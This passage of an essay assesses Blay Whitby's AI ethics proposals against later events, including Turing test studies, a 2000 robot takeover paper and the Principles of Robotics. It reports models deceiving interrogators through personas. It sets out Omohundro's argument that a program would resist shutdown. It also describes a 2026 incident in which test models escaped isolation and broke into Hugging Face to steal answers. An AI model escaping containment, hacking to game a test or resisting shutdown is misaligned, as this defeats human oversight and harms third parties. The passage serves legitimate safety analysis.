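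Jones and Bergen (2026) gave a fuller account, with an additional experiment, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose which was human. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

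Interrogators who could not tell the difference would choose the machine about half the time. The percentages below are how often they chose it.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not included |
| GPT-5 with persona | not included | not included | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
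| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not included |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not included |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not included |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games, or 73%, so interrogators judged it to be the human much more often than they chose the real human. The 15-minute experiment, with 205 new participants, answered the objection that five minutes is too short. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a test in Finnish, although only 36 people completed that experiment. Imitating people in speech has proved harder. People judged correctly about 73% of the time in the recorded dialogues that *Human or Machine?* (2026) covers.

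Whitby's forecast was wrong, because the models far exceeded the 30% that he had said they would not reach. He could reply that he had doubted whether a machine would pass the test "in its entirety", and no expert interrogated a model for several hours in these experiments. The models succeeded in roughly the way he had been most cynical about, through greater computing power, though they also needed vast amounts of human text. Their builders had no agreed theory of intelligence. In this respect, Turing's remark about experimental methods was a better guide than the example of the Wright brothers.

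The complaint that the test is all or nothing also looks weaker, because the table shows a range of scores. His complaint about illusion holds up better. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence. They argued that tricks alone could not explain the wins, because a machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

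### Profit and safety

If Whitby's prediction about profit was about imitation as a method, it has fared badly. Language models learn by imitating what people have written, and companies have built some of the most widely used AI products on them. Large sales don't guarantee profits, though, and some of the money may rest on a confusion that Whitby warned against. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Communications of the ACM that society was making "massive bets" on machines with general intelligence partly because language models seem to pass the Turing test. But customers also pay for these systems to write software and draft documents, and that demand does not depend on anyone mistaking the program for a person.

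The old joke about plentiful human intelligence was also poor economics, because an hour with a good tutor is still expensive in a world of billions of people. *AI Passed the Turing Test*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, argues that the abilities behind a convincing chatbot could give every child a personal tutor. A machine no better than a human tutor could still have many customers if it cost much less.

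Whitby's concern about safety was better founded. He warned that a machine able to pass the test "could have dangerous side-effects", but did not say what they were. Cameron Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that the models seem to be very good at it. His co-author Benjamin Bergen worried about people using bots to obtain social security numbers or votes. Participants in their study who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting them. Marcus also warned that language models can fool people into thinking they are human, and that users form a kind of relationship with the models and tell them their most private details.

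The experiments show that the machines can deceive people, but they don't measure how often anyone is harmed. Humanlike conversation can also do good. Third Way cites a Dartmouth study with positive results for a therapy chatbot, and such a program can be warm and fluent while making clear to patients that it is software. The evidence therefore supports a warning about machines that deceive people into thinking they are human, but not Whitby's broader claim that imitation is unlikely to produce safe applications.

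His best reply would be to separate how engineers build a system from what they build it to do. Models that learned from human text failed the Turing test with the students until someone told them to play an introverted teenager who used slang, and playing the character well partly meant hiding how much they knew. A customer who wants help with a contract or a program has no use for that character. The products that sell are mostly tools for work, which are useful partly because they are faster and better informed than a person. French's *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) similarly urged researchers to build computers that interact with people rather than imitate them. An August 2026 article in *Science*, which CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises, proposes judging an AI system by whether it suits its role, strengthens the people who work with it and benefits society.

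This reply preserves the case for building tools but weakens the flight analogy. Whitby had expected useful machines to come from general principles of intelligence, as aircraft came from aerodynamics. Engineers instead built them by training them on human writing, although he had told them not to copy people, and they still haven't found the general principles.

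## What became of Whitby's proposals after 1989

Soon after Whitby's book came out, another British group, the Council for Science and Society, wrote a code of practice for people who build expert systems, also called knowledge-based systems. It appeared in the Council's *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, which Oxford University Press dated 1989. Tebbutt (1988), in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, described it to readers of the magazine MacUser. The Council set out five ways in which expert systems can fail, and proposed a law to make clear to the public the nature of any system offered to them. It was most pessimistic about battle management systems, because nobody could test one in a realistic setting and so people could not know whether it worked "until it is too late". Parnas had made much the same argument about SDI.

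Tebbutt also reported how the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment classified AI researchers. "Believers" expected AI to improve justice, education and work. "Social critics" expected the systems to work but to strengthen whoever already held power, and "disbelievers" thought human knowledge too hard to formalise. The Council's proposed law would help a customer who had bought a useless system, but it would do little about the social critics' worry, because a lender can be entirely open about its expert system and still treat borrowers badly.

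Whitby cited the Council's book and the codes of the British Computer Society (BCS) and the ACM in "Ethical AI", a four-page opinion piece from 1991.

"Ethical AI" is also the title of a five-page chapter in Whitby's next book, *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (1996). Two chapters on AI and the law take up nineteen pages, and three on whether computers can reason morally, and what duties and rights they might have, take up thirty-eight. No chapter title mentions military funding. The publisher's description still lists programmers' legal and moral responsibilities among the book's topics, but Whitby was now giving more space to the moral status of machines. The two subjects are connected, because a company that can present its system as a moral agent can blame the system instead of itself. An academic journal published a seven-page review of the book in 1999, much longer than *Robotica*'s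 brief notice of the 1988 book.

### The takeover paper

Wiener had feared that people would lose control of machines, and Good's hopes depended on people keeping it. Whitby joined this debate in a co-authored paper, *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover* (2000), which was mainly a reply to Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Both had predicted that machines would come to dominate people. Whitby and his co-author thought such predictions unwise because journalists sensationalised them, giving the public a distorted picture of AI, and because some people used them to argue for legally limiting or banning AI research. Whitby taught AI and so had a stake in preventing a ban, but he and his co-author were open about this aim.

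In the section *The possibility of robot domination*, Whitby and his co-author conceded that a takeover was logically possible. The British social scientist Perri 6 had denied even that. He argued that machines would need vast knowledge of the world, judgement and an ability to act together, and that they could get these only by becoming full members of human society. Their rise would then look like a group of citizens gaining power by ordinary means. Whitby and his co-author answered that the knowledge would be expensive but attainable, and that purely rational machines might manage the judgement and joint action.

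They then argued, in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, that domination was not inevitable just because it was possible. Warwick had assumed that superior intelligence brings power, but the cleverest people do not rule human societies, and the authors suspected that academics flattered themselves by thinking intelligence led to power. Machines would also need a motive, because gaining power over people would take great effort. The authors saw no reason for a machine to make that effort unless people had programmed it to, and the problem would then be the familiar one of human malice.

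The authors argued that machines could rule people only if people made, and enforced, a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices. They therefore treated avoiding a takeover as crime prevention, in which people deny the machines motive, means and opportunity. Their practical advice included failsafe mechanisms, ethical programming and keeping human beings as the final arbiters of decisions. They expected society to adopt these measures because they thought most people in power had "the right stuff", a phrase for which they cited Whitby's 1988 book. They still wanted researchers to meet the highest ethical standards and to encourage public scrutiny of their work and the political assumptions behind it.

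Whitby and his co-author were less relaxed about machines being everywhere. When they presented the paper, someone objected that homes were already full of electric motors and no takeover seemed near. They replied in a note that motors do not run software or communicate with each other. Devices that do both could turn a "functional creep into a functional gallop". In *A metaphor*, they drew three rules from a comparison with chess: do not connect machines to the world without good reason and confidence, do not let the contest depend on one type of intelligence, and do not give machines a need or desire to play.

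The argument about motive is the most vulnerable part of the paper. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes a reply by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also uses a chess machine as his example. Suppose a program scores one point for each game it wins and would win another 1,000 games if left running. If its owner unplugs it now, it scores nothing more. An action with a 20% chance of preventing this is worth 200 points on average, so a program that maximizes its expected score will take that action, even without any desire to rule anyone, unless its designers have penalized the action in the score. The encyclopedia article *AI takeover* extends the point to power in general, which is useful for almost any goal because it brings resources and stops other people from interfering.

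Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported OpenAI's disclosure of a 2026 incident in which two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet through an unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. The test gave the models a motive that nobody had intended, and the precaution of keeping them disconnected from the outside world failed.

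Whitby and his co-author could point out that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved. The model's skill at breaking into computers did not give it power over their owners. They had also cited Bryson and Kime, who argued in *Just Another Artifact* (1998) that the real danger of AI is misuse, through carelessness or malevolence, by the people who control it. One can describe the break-in as carelessness of that kind. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), Agar gave a different reason for resisting calls to delay AI, arguing that people can reasonably expect to solve some problems that they cannot solve today.

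The loss-of-control tradition is more convincing about motive, but the paper is stronger on choice, since people decided to run that test and could have run it differently. However, the paper's claim that people would choose well was based on little more than a good opinion of those in power.

The authors also set aside a slower route to the same result, "cultural reliance", in which people might hand over power bit by bit because they cared more about comfort than control. To describe this attraction, they borrowed the phrase "warm electric blanket" from page 18 of Whitby's 1988 book. They thought that if people could avoid a tyranny, they could very probably avoid this too. That does not follow, because people who would fight a tyrant may not notice that they are gradually giving up decisions. Danaher later made the worry central in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*,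 arguing that robots will leave people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents.

### The Principles of Robotics

Whitby continued to criticise overclaiming. The University of Sussex's *Blay Whitby* page lists his 2010 article on robot nannies, titled "Oversold, unregulated, and unethical". That September he took part in a robotics retreat held by two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities. The participants drafted five rules, which the engineering council put online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) formally published the rules in *Principles of Robotics*. Whitby was one of the fourteen authors.

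The rule on responsibility begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Under it, people should design and operate robots, as far as practicable, to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. The fifth rule adds that "the person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed". This was meant to work something like the British register of car keepers. Suppose a hospital changes the speed setting on a lifting robot, which then drops a patient. The manufacturer and the hospital may share the fault, and a court can divide it between them, but the register would give the patient a name to start with, which somebody harmed by an expert system in 1988 would not have had.

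The other three rules require robots, as products, to be safe and secure, forbid designs that deceive vulnerable users, and forbid robots whose main purpose is to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". Because of this exception, researchers with military contracts are in about the same position as they were after the SDI dispute in 1985. Seven accompanying messages cover researchers' conduct, and include a commitment to contact journalists who have published erroneous stories about robots and a warning that bad practice "hurts us all".

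Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, examined the rules on safety and responsibility. She pointed out that people may judge responsibility differently when a robot replaces a human agent, and that existing law may need to develop. A patient can use a register to find out whom to sue, but someone still has to decide how much a hospital should have known about a machine that learns after delivery.

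Boden and colleagues did not intend the rules as hard law and attached no penalties, but the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. That is firmer evidence of use than exists for anything in the 1988 book.

### Registration and open letters

Rule 5 would identify a responsible person for each robot, whereas a professional register would identify people who are competent and bound by a code before they build anything. BCS argued for a register in *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, which dates from between the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the 2024 general election. It wanted every technologist in a high-stakes role, particularly in AI, to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics and competence, and it wanted chief executives to share the accountability. Its example of what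 can go wrong was the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers based on evidence from faulty accounting software.

BCS surveyed its British members in August 2023, and 81% of the 1,304 who replied thought it important for technologists to show their ethical credentials through recognised standards. Members of a professional body who choose to answer a survey on ethics are likely to favour professional ethics, so this figure is weak evidence of what programmers in general think. Their experiences at work are more informative. In the previous year 19% had faced an ethical challenge, and another 12% were not sure whether they had. When BCS asked how employers had helped, 41% of those who answered said they had received no support. Of that group, 13% reported threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs, and one wrote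 that they had been reprimanded for raising the issue.

The programmer at the savings firm could expect similar treatment, and registering her would not prevent it. BCS therefore also asked for protected routes for whistleblowers. Boddington (2017), in *Codes of Professional Ethics*, likewise held that a code works only with adequate backing from institutions and society, and that some codes make matters worse.

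Meanwhile, a separate occupation has emerged alongside AI development. *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), a study by the trade association techUK, describes "responsible AI practitioners", who turn principles such as fairness and safety into company procedures. They came from philosophy, law, computer science and business. Employers disagreed about where they belonged in a company and what authority they should have, and there was no standard training or career path. techUK compared the field to privacy work twenty years earlier and warned that it might be reduced to filling in checklists for regulators.

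Whitby asked the people who build AI to take responsibility for it. Ethics specialists have the time and training to do this job properly, but employing them also lets programmers treat ethics as another department's business. A specialist with no authority over the development team may not find out that a system's explanation facility is disabled until customers have been using the system for a year.

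AI practitioners have acted together most visibly by signing letters. In June 2024, according to The Hill, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but their employers. Six of them withheld their names. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees later signed "We Will Not Be Divided". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This was the closest parallel in years to the SDI dispute, although the signatories asked their employers to refuse the work rather than refusing it themselves,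 as Parnas had.

The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. That day, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the number passed 1,200 the next day. The signatories feared that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is a problem for the takeover paper's reliance on human choice, because people may all prefer a slower pace and still be unable to choose it separately.

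The AI commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. He admired the wording, which let people with different views of the risk support the same request. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He argued that if experts disagreed like that over whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Its engineers, he added, would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

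His comparison also shows what the signatories lacked. In many places a bridge needs the approval of a licensed engineer, who can lose that licence for approving a dangerous one. The signatories had practical knowledge of AI and were willing to use it in public, as Whitby and Rosenberg had both wanted. But they took on no duties towards each other or the public, and no body could discipline them. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, so signing was easier for many of them than resigning had been for Parnas. By 2026 AI had codes, specialists and practitioners who spoke out together, but unlike medicine it had no control over who could practise.

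### Codes for models

Some companies have built their rules into their products. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026, to guide their development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell reported that the draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities.

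A model that reliably followed a code forbidding it to break into other companies' systems would have left Hugging Face alone. A code for people would have raised other questions about the incident, such as who approved a test that rewarded breaking into computers and whether anyone was assigned to watch the models while it ran. Hugging Face found the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, and a code for models would not cover how closely OpenAI's staff should watch a test or how soon they should warn an outside company.

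Boden and colleagues had objected to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics because they tell robots how to behave, as if robots were people. They thought rules should address the people who design, sell and use the machines. Microsoft's draft partly escapes this objection if it is read as a specification that engineers have to meet, because somebody then has to answer for a model that breaks it. A professional society can expel a member for misconduct, but nobody can expel a model, and the company that wrote the model's code of conduct can also rewrite it. An engineer whose employer weakens the rules on human control would need her own professional code to appeal to.

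### Who cited the book

Little evidence connects any of this with the 1988 book. Whitby himself cited it in 1991, in his paper on the Turing test and again in 2000, so a citation count would overstate its influence on others. The Principles of Robotics do not cite it, even though he helped to write them. Neither does the BCS paper, though its short reading list contains only material from 2023.

Boddington's chapter is a better test, because it comes from *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a book on almost exactly the subject of Whitby's code. None of the chapter's 55 references is to Whitby's own work. Boddington did cite Bryson's account of how the Principles of Robotics came about, and had already written a commentary on them, so she knew work that Whitby had contributed to.

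Whitby may have brought ideas from his 1988 book to the 2010 retreat. But thirteen other people also put their names to the result, and one of them, Boden, had been giving engineers similar advice since 1977.
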